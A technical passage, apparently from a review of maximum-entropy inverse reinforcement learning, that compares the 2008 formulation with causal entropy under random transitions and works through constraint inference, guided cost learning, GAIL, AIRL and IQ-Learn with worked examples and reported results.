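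KL(p‖q) = E[Σ ln π(a_t|s_t)] = −H(a‖s).

Minimising the divergence from the dynamics is therefore the same as maximising causal entropy. The two models have the same objective and feature constraints and differ only in which distributions they allow. The hand calculations below apply both models to the driver who reaches town on 7/8 of trips, with a single reward weight on the town.

| Distributions allowed | Shortcut probability | Bridge open, given shortcut | Weight on town | KL(p‖q) |
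|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any over feasible trajectories (2008) | 0.417 | 0.70 | 0.85 | −0.645 |
| Only realisable ones (causal entropy) | 0.250 | 0.50 | 2.20 | −0.562 |

The 2008 model achieves a lower divergence because it allows more distributions. The inferred wish to reach town is also much weaker, because favourable odds on the bridge now account for part of the driver's success and the road choices account for less.

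On this map, realisability amounts to one extra linear constraint, that lucky and unlucky shortcuts must be equally probable. The constraint's Lagrange multiplier divides the weight of the lucky shortcut by 3 and multiplies that of the unlucky one by 3. The causal formula makes the same adjustment by subtracting luck in the exponent. Reaching town by the shortcut is worth ln 3, or 1.10, more than the shortcut's average outcome, and the queue is worth 1.10 less.

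### Computing the formula exactly

The forward pass published in 2008 uses the true transition probabilities where the formula implies tilted ones. Snoswell and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the heuristic treatment of random outcomes. They found it again in a 2010 revision of the 2008 paper, which is a different document from the causal-entropy paper, also from 2010. They report that Ziebart confirmed in correspondence that both algorithms compute the feature counts only approximately.

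Their proof uses a world in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. With two such states, A and B, and a reward of 1 at A only, the formula puts the agent at A with probability e/(1 + e), or 73 per cent, at every step. The published forward pass gives 50 per cent, whatever the reward. That figure is wrong as a calculation of Equation 4, but it is the only possible prediction for a real agent, because the agent's actions do not affect where it goes. An algorithm that computes the formula exactly therefore reproduces its overestimate of how often the agent reaches the rewarded state.

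The exact algorithm combines two running totals. The forward total α_t(s) is the weight of all partial trajectories that reach s at step t, and the backward total β(s') is the weight of all continuations from s'. If rewards depend only on states, the probability that the agent moves from s to s' by action a at step t is

α_t(s) · P(s'|s,a) · β(s') / Z.

The factor β(s'), which the published forward pass leaves out, makes moves to promising states more frequent. If the starting state is random, β also makes promising starting states more likely.

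Demonstrations often differ in length, and summing over every possible length takes time proportional to the square of the longest. The team avoided this by padding shorter trips. A finished trip moves to a dummy state and stays there, without reward, until all trips have the same length. The time then grows only in proportion to that length. In the team's tests, this made the program about 10 times faster on a small grid and about 100 times faster on a larger one.

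The clearest test of reward quality used FrozenLake, a standard task in which an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with holes. The team learned a reward from 50 demonstrations, used it to plan a policy, and measured how much less true value that policy achieved than the best policy, summed over all states. They repeated the test 50 times.

| Algorithm | Value lost | Log-likelihood of the demonstrations |
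|---|---:|---:|
| Exact | 55.2 ± 18.3 | −133 ± 7.8 |
| 2008 | 634.0 ± 0.0 | −336 ± 31.2 |
| 2010 revision | 596.7 ± 3.9 | −365 ± 33.0 |

The difference is large, but it has more than one possible cause. FrozenLake trips vary in length, and the published algorithms assume all trips are equally long. The test also doesn't include a causal-entropy model, so it shows that an exact fit of the 2008 formula can beat an inexact one, but not that the formula is a good choice for slippery ice.

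One detail suggests that it isn't an ideal choice. The exact algorithm's error on FrozenLake did not fall to zero with more demonstrations. The team traced this to the demonstrator, whose optimal policy reached the goal in only about 82 per cent of episodes. When they removed the failed episodes, the error did fall to zero. A model that lets agents influence chance treats a fall through the ice as partly intended, so the failures affect the fit in the same way as the cautious driver's unlucky shortcut. Removing them makes the data look as if they came from an agent as lucky as the formula assumes.

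The team's test on taxi trips in Porto was much larger, with 292,604 road segments and 19,359 trips, of which they withheld 5,808 for testing. Training took about eight hours on a 24-core machine. The 2008 algorithm and a model with random reward weights each matched only about a tenth as much distance as the shortest route or the exact algorithm did.

Tilted transitions cannot explain this result, because each turn in Porto has only one outcome. The random starting points and the wide variation in trip length are more likely causes, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The result is also hard to reconcile with the 79 per cent of distance that Ziebart and colleagues matched in Pittsburgh, although they considered only reasonably good routes, which may have prevented some of these errors.

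Even an exact fit leaves a mismatch between how the reward is learned and how it is used. Snoswell and colleagues acknowledge that they learn the reward for the trajectory distribution, while they and others plan with it as if they had learned it for an ordinary stationary policy, because such policies are easier to evaluate. Their experiments suggest that this often works, but they do not yet know when.

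## Continuous motion and inferred constraints

On a road map, a program can compute Z exactly by adding up weights one place at a time, because the number of places is finite. A robot arm's joints can take any angle and any speed, so Z becomes an integral over every possible sequence of motor commands. A grid makes the number of states finite, but it soon becomes too large. With ten values for each angle and speed, an arm with four joints has 100 million states. A program can instead estimate Z from a small part of the space of motions, but it may leave out possible motions or count impossible ones.

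### Fitting the neighbourhood of a demonstration

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, estimate Z from the shape of the reward around each demonstration. They consider only deterministic tasks of fixed length, in which the starting state and the sequence of actions u determine the whole trajectory. If r(u) is the total reward, the 2008 formula gives the density

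P(u) = exp(r(u)) / ∫ exp(r(ũ)) dũ.

The integral is easy when r is quadratic, so they replace r near the demonstration with a quadratic approximation:

r(ũ) ≈ r(u) + (ũ − u)ᵀg + ½(ũ − u)ᵀH(ũ − u).

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the total reward with respect to each action, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If the reward curves downwards in every direction, the exponential of this expression is a Gaussian bump of known volume. Dividing by that volume gives the Laplace approximation,

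ln P(u) ≈ ½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ ln|−H| − (d/2) ln 2π,

where d is the number of action values in the sequence. (The paper's final formula omits the minus sign before H, although its derivation includes it.) The first term is zero if the demonstration is exactly at a peak and negative otherwise. The second grows with the steepness of the peak. The fit therefore looks for a reward that puts each demonstration at the top of a steep peak.

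Suppose a driver passes an obstacle on the left, although the best route on the right is worth 3 units more and its peak has the same shape. The exact Z includes both peaks, and the right-hand one has e³, or about 20, times the weight of the left. The exact density of the driver's route is therefore about 1/21 of the Laplace estimate, which leaves out the right-hand peak. Levine and Koltun consider this omission an advantage when demonstrators are only locally optimal, like a driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poorly chosen route. They acknowledge that the method wastes information when the demonstrator did choose the best route overall.

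The dynamics enter through g and H, because an action also changes later states. If each action simply adds to a position, the first action shifts every later position by the same amount, and its slope must include the slopes of the reward at all of them. In general, a matrix J records how each action affects each later state. A program builds it by multiplying the derivatives of the dynamics from step to step. With subscripts for derivatives with respect to actions and states,

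g = g_u + J·g_x and H = H_u + J·H_x·Jᵀ + (a term for the curvature of the dynamics).

Using the full H takes time proportional to the cube of the trajectory's length. Levine and Koltun's faster version drops the last term, which makes the time proportional to the length but treats the dynamics as linear around the demonstration. If the driver steers slightly differently, the linear model moves the car along a straight line where a real car would follow an arc, so Z includes some motions the car could not quite make. A Gaussian is also unbounded, so it can include steering angles beyond the car's limit. Levine and Koltun found that the version without linearisation gave similar results in their tests.

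In a simulated navigation task, Levine and Koltun's method learned the right behaviour from locally optimal demonstrations. The grid version of the 2008 method and Dvijotham and Todorov's method did not, regardless of how many examples they had. On simulated arms, the grid version became intractable with more than two links. Levine and Koltun also used their method to learn three driving styles from 13-second human demonstrations in a simulator. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h against the human's 158.2, but the learned tailgater averaged only 97.5 km/h against the human's 115.3.

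### Sampled and fixed sets of trajectories

Path-integral IRL, which Aghasadeghi and Bretl introduced in 2011 and Kalakrishnan and colleagues took up in 2013, samples trajectories around the demonstrations. In its simplest form, such an estimate replaces the integral with a sum:

P(τ) ≈ exp(R(τ)) / Σ exp(R(τ_k)),

where the sum covers the demonstration and the samples. If a demonstration has a reward of −2 and two nearby samples have rewards of −3, the demonstration gets a probability of 58 per cent. If a route on the far side of an obstacle has a reward of −1, including it would lower this to 22 per cent, but a sampler that stays near the demonstration never finds it. The sum also gives too much weight to regions that the sampler visits often. Importance sampling, which later methods combine with learned policies, corrects for this.

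Whether the samples are feasible depends on how the program generates them. If it varies the motor commands and simulates the results, every sample obeys the simulated dynamics. If it shifts points on the path directly, some samples may require accelerations that the motors cannot produce, and these still count towards Z.

Researchers in human-robot interaction often compute the probabilities over a finite set of trajectories. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) object that near-duplicates in the set distort these probabilities. For example, if one route passes to the left of an obstacle and three nearly identical routes pass to the right, and all four are equally good, the exponential formula gives the left route a probability of only 1/4.

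Their remedy, LESS, divides each weight by the density of similar trajectories:

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / D(τ),

where D(τ) adds up the similarity of τ to every trajectory in the set. Similarity falls as the features of two trajectories grow further apart. If the three routes on the right count as identical, each has a density of 3 and the left route has a density of 1, so the left route's probability rises to 1/2.

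Bobu and colleagues tested this on people recruited online, who chose routes across a small grid. Forty participants saw one good route on each side, and 47.5 per cent of them went left. Another 37 saw the same left route with three similar routes on the right, and 41 per cent of them went left. For this second group, the exponential formula predicted 23 per cent and LESS predicted 47.5 per cent. The observed share differed statistically significantly from the exponential prediction but not from the LESS prediction. With so few people, the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that LESS is accurate.

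The team then asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a coffee mug, in one task keeping the mug away from a laptop. They inferred each person's preferences ten times, using a different random set of trajectories each time. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results than the exponential formula with sets of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but there was no significant difference with 300 or 1,000. When the team pooled all 12 demonstrations, the exponential formula was more consistent. They suggest that demonstrations with few similar alternatives dominate its estimate, which makes the estimate stable but not necessarily right. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the experiment could measure only consistency.

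### Learning which trajectories are forbidden

The set of allowed trajectories can itself be what the observer wants to learn. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the reward as known and infer constraints, which are states, actions or features that the demonstrator must avoid. If every demonstration satisfies a set of constraints C, the likelihood of N demonstrations is

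P(demonstrations | C) = ∏ exp(R(τ_i)) / Z(C)^N,

where Z(C) sums only over trajectories that C allows. The numerator does not depend on C. The most likely constraints are therefore the ones that reduce Z the most without forbidding any demonstration.

Suppose four routes, A to D, have rewards of −1, −2, −2 and −4. A driver makes three trips, taking B twice and C once. The table below compares possible constraints.

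| Forbidden routes | Z | Probability of B, and of C | Likelihood of the three trips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.657 | 0.206 | 0.009 |
| A | 0.289 | 0.468 | 0.103 |
| D | 0.639 | 0.212 | 0.010 |
| A and D | 0.271 | 0.500 | 0.125 |

Forbidding A makes the record almost 12 times as likely, because A is the best route and the driver never took it. Forbidding D raises the likelihood only slightly, since a driver would rarely take such a poor route anyway. Forbidding an unused route always raises the likelihood, so without some limit, the best explanation would forbid everything the driver did not do.

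Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time and stop when the next one would reduce the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the model by no more than a chosen threshold. In the example, forbidding A reduces the divergence by 0.82 and then forbidding D would reduce it by 0.07, so with their usual threshold of 0.1 they forbid only A. They prove that the first i constraints remove at least a fraction 1 − ((i−1)/i)^i of the probability that the best set of i constraints could remove. This fraction is 75 per cent for two constraints and never falls below 63 per cent.

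The inference depends heavily on the assumed reward. If the driver avoids A because of its scenery, and the observer's reward leaves scenery out, the method wrongly infers that A is closed. The method also needs demonstrations that never violate the constraint, because a single trip on A would rule out a closure.

On a simulated nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm inferred only correct constraints, but it missed some that the demonstrators had little reason to violate, such as a ban on diagonal moves up and to the left when the goal lay to the right. Lower thresholds and fewer demonstrations produced more false constraints. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The team had already learned a reward from people walking through the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also inferred three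 constraints in places where there was no obstacle.

### Constraints when outcomes are random

The likelihood formula above is exact only for deterministic dynamics. On the small map, banning every trajectory through the queue removes the unlucky shortcut but leaves the lucky one. Equation 4 then gives the shortcut a probability of 1/3, as if the bridge were always open, just as it did with a penalty of −100.

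In an appendix, Scobee and Sastry suggest adjusting the transition probabilities, assuming that the record excludes trips that end in forbidden states. If the driver takes the shortcut one time in four and the record omits every trip that ends in the queue, one recorded trip in seven uses the shortcut, and the bridge is open on all of those shortcut trips. They emphasise that the adjusted probabilities describe the selected record, not the real bridge.

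McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, use causal entropy instead, with the true dynamics, and make the constraint apply to risks. A chance constraint forbids an action if its probability of leading to a dangerous state s' exceeds a tolerance ψ(s'):

P(s'|s,a) ≤ ψ(s').

With a tolerance of 0.25 for the queue, the driver is not allowed to take the shortcut, so both trajectories that use it are removed. The remaining distribution is realisable because the constraint removes a choice that the driver controls and does not change the bridge.

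For each candidate constraint, the algorithm divides exp V(s0) with the constraint by exp V(s0) without it, where V is the causal soft value. The constraint with the lowest ratio has the highest likelihood. If the observer thinks the queue is as good as the town, the two roads start out equally likely. Forbidding the shortcut then halves exp V(s0) and doubles the probability of every recorded detour. One backward pass computes the ratios, with the same order of computation as in the deterministic method.

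McPherson and colleagues set each tolerance as low as the demonstrations allow, which makes the method sensitive to a single risky choice. The cautious driver took the shortcut on two of 200 trips, each time accepting a 1/2 chance of the queue. The tolerance must therefore be at least 1/2, which permits the shortcut and so can't explain the 198 detours. Even one shortcut would have had this effect, whether or not the bridge was open.

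The test used a grid where each move has a 10 per cent chance of going in one of the seven other directions, with 100 simulated demonstrations and a tolerance of 0.25 throughout. According to the text, the algorithm recovered the true constraints by its fifth step, but according to the figure caption, at the sixth step it chose a false constraint on the edge of the demonstrated area and missed true ones beyond it. The test also provides little evidence about tolerance for risk, because a slip reaches any particular neighbouring cell with a probability of about 1.4 per cent, far below the 0.25 tolerance, while a deliberate move reaches its target 90 per cent of the time. The constraint therefore amounts to a rule against aiming for a forbidden cell. The simulated demonstrators also followed the choice model that the algorithm assumes.

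*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still classifies maximum-entropy constraint inference under deterministic environments, where it is one of the most studied approaches.

### Constraints on a coarse grid

Constraint inference in this form needs a finite list of states, so continuous motion again requires a grid. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, examined how coarse the grid can be. For each cell and action, they simulated the true dynamics from the centre of the cell for a fixed time and moved the system to the centre of whichever cell it reached. They also recorded the constraints it crossed on the way, so that a long step could not jump over a forbidden region.

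This rounding removes possible motions and adds impossible ones. In the coarsest pendulum model, each cell is 0.63 radians wide. At a speed of 0.6 radians per second, the pendulum moves only 0.12 radians in a 0.2-second step, so the model returns it to the cell's centre and it may never leave the cell. At 1.8 radians per second, it moves 0.36 radians, just enough to enter the next cell, and the model advances it by 0.63 radians, as if it were moving at 3.1 radians per second.

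The inferred constraints were nevertheless fairly accurate. With a suitable time step and grids of 100 to 1,600 cells, the method usually ranked the true constraint among the five most likely of 100 candidates after nine demonstrations. Results were steadier with at least 400 cells. To infer constraints, a simulated trajectory needs to cross the right regions but does not have to follow the exact path. In a four-dimensional pendulum model of a person standing up, the two most likely constraints closely matched the true one with a grid of 2,500 states and five simulated demonstrations. The team hopes to use the method to find movements that people with back pain avoid.

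Stocking and colleagues also estimate how confident one can be in a constraint. If an unconstrained demonstrator would violate it with probability Φ on each trip, and N trips all respect it, Bayes' theorem gives

P(constraint | N trips) = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − Φ)^N],

where p is the probability before any trips. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator by mistake.) In the four-route example, an unconstrained driver would take A with probability 0.56. If p is 1/2, three trips that avoid A raise the probability of a ban to 92 per cent, while for D the figure is only 52 per cent. The calculation assumes that there is at most one constraint and that the reward is correct.

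### Demonstrators with different preferences

Assuming a known reward is hard to justify when demonstrators want different things. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the constraints shared by several kinds of expert from a mixture of their unlabelled demonstrations. Its algorithm, MOCI, repeatedly estimates which kind of expert produced each demonstration, fits reward weights for each kind, and adds constraints that make the full set of demonstrations more likely.

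In the main test, on a deterministic grid, ten demonstrations came from an expert who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks. Neither could enter water. MOCI correctly identified the water as forbidden, but it also misclassified ordinary cells that neither expert had visited. On a five-by-five grid, its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for maximum likelihood constraint inference, which assumes a single known reward, and 0.36 for *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which learns the constraints with a neural network. If each of the 25 cells counts as either allowed or forbidden, these errors correspond to averages of about 0.7, 6 and 9 wrong cells.

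Distinguishing the two kinds of expert does not seem to account for most of this improvement. In a separate comparison over 50 random sets of demonstrations, MOCI had an average error of 0.0233 with two sets of preferences and 0.0267 with one, with standard deviations above 0.03. Fitting the reward instead of fixing it in advance may explain more of the improvement, but the comparison with the older methods does not isolate that effect.

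## Learning from samples when the dynamics are unknown

Most of the methods above need the transition probabilities, which an observer of real robots or roads seldom has. A program can instead learn from trips in the real system. A driver who doesn't know how often the bridge is open can still drive to it many times and record what happens. Every recorded trip is necessarily a feasible trajectory, and with a little algebra, a program can fit a reward using the 2008 formula without estimating how often the bridge is open.

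### A ratio in which the dynamics cancel

To fit the formula, a program needs the average features under P(τ) ∝ q(τ)·exp(R(τ)), but it can collect trips only by running some policy π. Importance sampling corrects for the difference by weighting each trip by the ratio of the two probabilities. Let D(τ) be the product of the starting and transition probabilities along a trajectory, π(τ) the product of the sampling policy's action probabilities, and U(τ) the same product for a baseline policy in the prior, so that q = D·U. The weight is

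w(τ) = [D(τ) · U(τ) · exp(R(τ))] / [D(τ) · π(τ)] = U(τ) · exp(R(τ)) / π(τ).

The dynamics term D(τ) cancels in the weight w(τ) because the target and sampling distributions share the same dynamics. Trips sampled on the real road already follow the true transition probabilities, so the program never has to compute them. It estimates the average features as Σ w(τ)f(τ) / Σ w(τ), where both sums are over the sampled trips.

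Suppose the driver tosses a coin at s0 on each of 400 trips, and the rewards are again 1 in town and −100 in the queue. About 200 trips take the detour, 100 find the bridge open and 100 end in the queue. The coin makes both roads equally likely, so with a uniform baseline the weights are proportional to e, e and e⁻¹⁰⁰. The weighted shares are 2/3, 1/3 and almost zero, which are the probabilities in Equation 4. Half of the sampled shortcuts ended in the queue, but the weighting almost removes them from the distribution. Although the samples are feasible, no driver could produce the distribution that the program estimates from them.

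A program can avoid this by running the policy it is evaluating and taking an unweighted average of the samples, so that unlucky attempts at a shortcut count as much as lucky ones. Abbeel and Ng obtained feature expectations this way. The method also suits causal entropy if the program can find the soft-optimal policy for each trial reward by interacting with the real system.

### Relative entropy IRL

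Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the cancellation to fit rewards without a model. They consider trajectory distributions whose feature averages match the demonstrations within a tolerance set from the number of demonstrations, and choose the one closest in KL divergence to the distribution a baseline policy produces. The solution is the reweighted prior above, and each gradient step compares the demonstrated features with the weighted average over sampled trajectories.

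The sampling policy is only a means of collecting data, but the baseline policy is part of the model, so changing it changes the inferred reward. For the cautious driver, who took the detour on 198 of 200 trips, a uniform baseline gives s1 a weight of 4.60, as before. If the baseline already takes the detour 90 per cent of the time, the weight falls to ln 11, or 2.40, because the reward accounts only for the driver's departure from the baseline. Both fits make the queue as attractive as the town.

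Boularias and colleagues compared their method with a model-based maximum-entropy method, which first estimated the dynamics from sampled trips. One test used a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, where changes of speed succeeded 90 per cent of the time at low speed and 20 per cent at high speed. With ten demonstrations, both methods learned nearly optimal rewards. The model-based method had an advantage because it was given a list of the possible next states and had to estimate only the probability of success.

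The second test was a 50 by 50 grid in which moves succeeded 70 per cent of the time. The trajectories started from random squares, which left the model-based method with an inaccurate estimated model. It failed to learn the high reward at the goal, and its policies had an average return of zero. The relative entropy method learned a reward similar to the expert's after only ten sampled trajectories. This is good evidence for avoiding a poor model, but little evidence of how the formula treats chance, because an agent that slips into a neighbouring square can usually walk back.

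In the third test, a simulated robot learned the game of ball-in-a-cup from 10 recorded human movements, with 290 reward features. Once the method had 1,000 sampled trajectories, the policies succeeded every time in all three runs. Each run began its search near another recorded human movement.

### Guided cost learning

Random exploration becomes hopeless in longer tasks. If only one sequence of 20 two-way choices reaches the goal, a coin-tossing sampler finds it about once in a million trips, and until then its estimate of Z leaves out the most important trajectory. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, therefore improve the sampler while they learn the reward. They write the reward as a cost c, its negative, and minimise

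(average cost of the demonstrations) + ln [ (1/M) Σ exp(−c(τ_j)) / q(τ_j) ],

where the sum covers M sampled trajectories and q here is the density of the sampler, not the prior. The second term estimates ln Z.

The method alternates between updating the cost, which is a neural network, and adjusting the controller. It first runs the current controller on the robot and fits the cost using all the samples collected so far. It then adjusts the controller to have low cost and high entropy, so that new samples come from the regions that contribute most to Z. For this adjustment, it fits linear dynamics to the latest samples and limits how much the controller can change in one step. The method also adds the demonstrations to the samples. Otherwise, it could keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations without the resulting increase in Z appearing in its estimate.

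Earlier work on path-integral IRL had suggested leaving out the importance weights. Finn and colleagues tested this on a simulated point mass, using 40 demonstrations from known distributions. With the weights, the method came close to both the mean and the variance of the true motion. Without them, it recovered a similar mean but greatly overestimated the variance. Without the entropy term, the variance fell to zero.

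The main test used a PR2, a two-armed robot, which learned from 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. One task was to place a plate in a rack, and the other was to pour 15 almonds into a cup that the robot had to locate by camera. Pouring was scored by the share of almonds that landed in the cup. The last column shows the results of training a new controller on the same learned cost.

| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, controller | Guided cost learning, cost reused |
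|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Placing a plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The controller poured well, but a new controller trained using only the learned cost did poorly. The team explains that for complex skills, the learned costs tend to account for the demonstrations only locally. The new controller's result, 34 per cent, is the more relevant figure for anyone who wants the reward itself.

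Guided cost learning uses the deterministic formula, exp(−c)/Z, so its target contains no transition probabilities. If q(τ) included the odds of the bridge, dividing by it would remove them, and the detour and the lucky shortcut would each get probability 1/2. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in a footnote to *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that the formula assumes a deterministic next state. They add that the analysis stays largely the same for random outcomes, because the transition probabilities don't depend on the cost and factor out of all likelihood ratios.

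These probabilities do cancel, but the remaining factor differs between the two models. Under causal entropy, the best policy's action probabilities multiply to exp(R(τ) − V(s0) − luck), with luck defined as before. Dividing exp(R(τ)) by this product gives a weight of exp(V(s0) + luck), so the weights favour lucky trips even when the sampler is the best policy.

If the queue has a reward of −1 instead of −100, the weights multiply each lucky shortcut by e and divide each unlucky one by e. This raises the shortcut's share from the causal policy's 26.9 per cent to Equation 4's 36.2 per cent, and the bridge is open on 88 per cent of the reweighted shortcut trips. With a reward of −100, the causal policy would almost never try the shortcut. The program's estimate would then look sensible only because the sample was too small to include the lucky trips, to which the formula gives a third of the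 probability. This problem probably mattered little on the PR2, since a gripped plate goes more or less where the motors push it.

### Imitation from the causal-entropy problem

The same paper by Finn, Christiano and colleagues shows that guided cost learning is equivalent to a special kind of generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator, which produces samples, against a discriminator, which estimates whether a sample is real or generated. In guided cost learning, the controller is the generator and the cost is part of the discriminator.

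Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, arrived at a GAN from causal-entropy IRL. They asked why anyone who only wants to imitate an expert should learn a cost first. Their argument uses the occupancy measure ρ(s,a), the discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. Any valid occupancy measure satisfies

Σ_a ρ(s,a) = P(s0 = s) + γ Σ P(s|s',a) ρ(s',a),

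where the last sum runs over all previous states s' and actions a. An agent can therefore arrive in a state only as often as its actions and the true dynamics bring it there. Each valid ρ belongs to exactly one policy, so every candidate solution is realisable.

With no restriction on the cost, learning a cost by causal-entropy IRL and then finding the best policy for it yields a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The costs act as Lagrange multipliers for the matching conditions, as the reward weights did in 2008. Adding a penalty ψ on the cost relaxes exact matching to closeness in some sense that depends on ψ. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that leads to the problem

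minimise D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π),

where H is causal entropy, λ sets its importance and D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the sum of the KL divergences of the two occupancy measures from their average. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which deals with imitation in groups of agents, still presents the method in this form.

The algorithm, GAIL, estimates the divergence by training a discriminator on state-action pairs. Suppose the cautious driver takes the shortcut on 1 per cent of trips and the imitator takes it on 10 per cent. An ideal discriminator attributes a given shortcut to the imitator with probability 0.1/0.11, or 91 per cent. The imitator then adjusts its policy to make such confident attributions rarer, collects new trips and trains the discriminator again. These trips carry no exponential weights, so half of the imitator's shortcuts end in the queue, as they do on the road.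 *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020) contrasts GAIL with the GAN version of guided cost learning, which matches distributions over whole trajectories instead of state-action occupancies.

On nine simulated control tasks, Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with two feature-based methods and with behavioural cloning, which fits the expert's actions by ordinary supervised learning. GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance on the harder tasks. On a simulated humanoid it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, whereas cloning never exceeded 60 per cent. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on Reacher, an arm-reaching task. Training GAIL took about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert on the true cost. Although causal entropy motivates the method, Ho and Ermon set λ, the weight on the entropy term, to zero on every task except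 Reacher, so the term contributed little to the results.

GAIL handles random transitions correctly but does not recover a reward function. Once imitation is perfect, the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every state and action, so it does not indicate which actions are better. If the town repairs the bridge, the imitator will still take the detour 99 per cent of the time, because it has no reward with which to compute a better plan.

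### Adversarial IRL and the advantage function

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that survives such changes. Their method, AIRL, keeps GAIL's training loop but gives the discriminator a fixed form:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / [exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)].

When the policy matches the expert's policy π_E, the best discriminator gives 1/2 everywhere. Then exp f(s,a) = π_E(a|s), and if the expert follows the causal-entropy model,

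f(s,a) = ln π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

This difference is the advantage, the amount by which an action's value exceeds the soft value of its state. The policy trains on the reward ln D − ln(1 − D), which equals f(s,a) − ln π(a|s), so it maximises f plus causal entropy.

This part of the argument does not require deterministic dynamics. However, Fu and colleagues also justify the discriminator's gradient, starting from the transition probabilities multiplied by the exponentiated reward. This is the 2008 formula. They describe their framework as causal entropy, but the formula agrees with causal entropy only if the dynamics are deterministic. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which extends the method to several agents, introduces it with the same formula.

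An advantage function learned under one set of dynamics is a poor reward under another. For the cautious driver, the advantage is −0.01 for the detour and −4.61 for the shortcut. An agent that plans with these values as rewards after the repair still takes the detour 99 per cent of the time, because they are the log-probabilities of the old policy's choices.

The ambiguity behind this has a precise form, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of each step, for any function Φ of the state, never changes the optimal policy. Without discounting, the additions along a trajectory cancel except at its two ends. AIRL therefore splits f into a reward g and a shaping term h:

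f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and the states are sufficiently connected, then a perfect fit gives g = r and h = V, each up to a constant. When the dynamics are random, they suggest viewing f(s,a,s') as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

A hand calculation shows that this estimate can fail on the small map. The bridge is open equally often for the expert and the imitator, so once a driver takes the shortcut, the outcome doesn't help the discriminator distinguish between them. The best f must therefore have the same value for both outcomes. This forces h(s2) = h(s3), although the queue may be far worse than the town. Working through the equations to the end of the trip with γ = 1 gives s2 and s3 the same reward and s1 a reward of 4.60. An ideal AIRL discriminator thus reproduces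 the exact fit of Equation 4.

There is a similar gap in the proof of a second theorem, which is that any state-only reward that gives the right optimal policy in the training environment gives the right one under all dynamics. The equations in the proof contain averages over next states, but the conclusion drawn from them is that all possible next states share the same potential. This follows if each action has one outcome. With random outcomes, only the averages for different actions need to agree, and raising the potential of the town while lowering that of the queue by the same amount leaves the average unchanged.

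In MDPs with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition matrices, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, while AIRL with a state-action reward recovered a shaped advantage. The state-only result may therefore extend beyond the theorem's deterministic case.

In a harder test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the team then disabled and shrank two of its legs. AIRL's state-only reward transferred to the altered ant, though a new policy trained on it scored 130.3, less than half the 315.5 of one trained on the true reward. The policy GAIL had learned before the change scored −58.8, and the GAN version of guided cost learning scored −43.4 at best. The ant trained on AIRL's reward turned round and crawled with its hind legs, while those using the other two methods failed to move forward.

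AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well on ordinary imitation, with 50 demonstrations and no change in dynamics. AIRL scored 1,239 on the intact ant and 1,840 on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, while GAIL scored 1,359 and 1,643. The GAN version of guided cost learning scored only 461 and −671, which Fu and colleagues attribute to a discriminator that overfits when it classifies whole trajectories. Restricting AIRL to a state-only reward cut its Half-Cheetah score to 892, so the restriction that helps transfer can make imitation worse.

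### Successors that average over outcomes

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the contest between two models. In the causal-entropy model, the action values Q determine both the policy and the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')], where V is the soft value computed from Q.

Their method therefore learns only Q. Under suitable penalties on the reward, the objective is concave in Q, so any local maximum is also a global one. They report that the method outperformed earlier ones on Atari games by a factor of 3 to 7 with a third of the practice, and that the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true ones.

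The formula averages over next states, but a recorded trip shows only one outcome of each action. With Garg and colleagues' quadratic penalty αr², substituting the observed V(s') for the average adds an unintended penalty of αγ²Var(V(s')). This extra penalty would push a program towards giving the town and the queue similar values, much as an ideal AIRL discriminator is pushed to do. The extra penalty disappears if each action has only one possible outcome.

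*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) focuses on guarantees that hold after a limited number of fitting steps.

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, change AIRL specifically for random outcomes. They replace the sampled shaping term with its average under a learned transition model:

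f(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[h(s')] − h(s).

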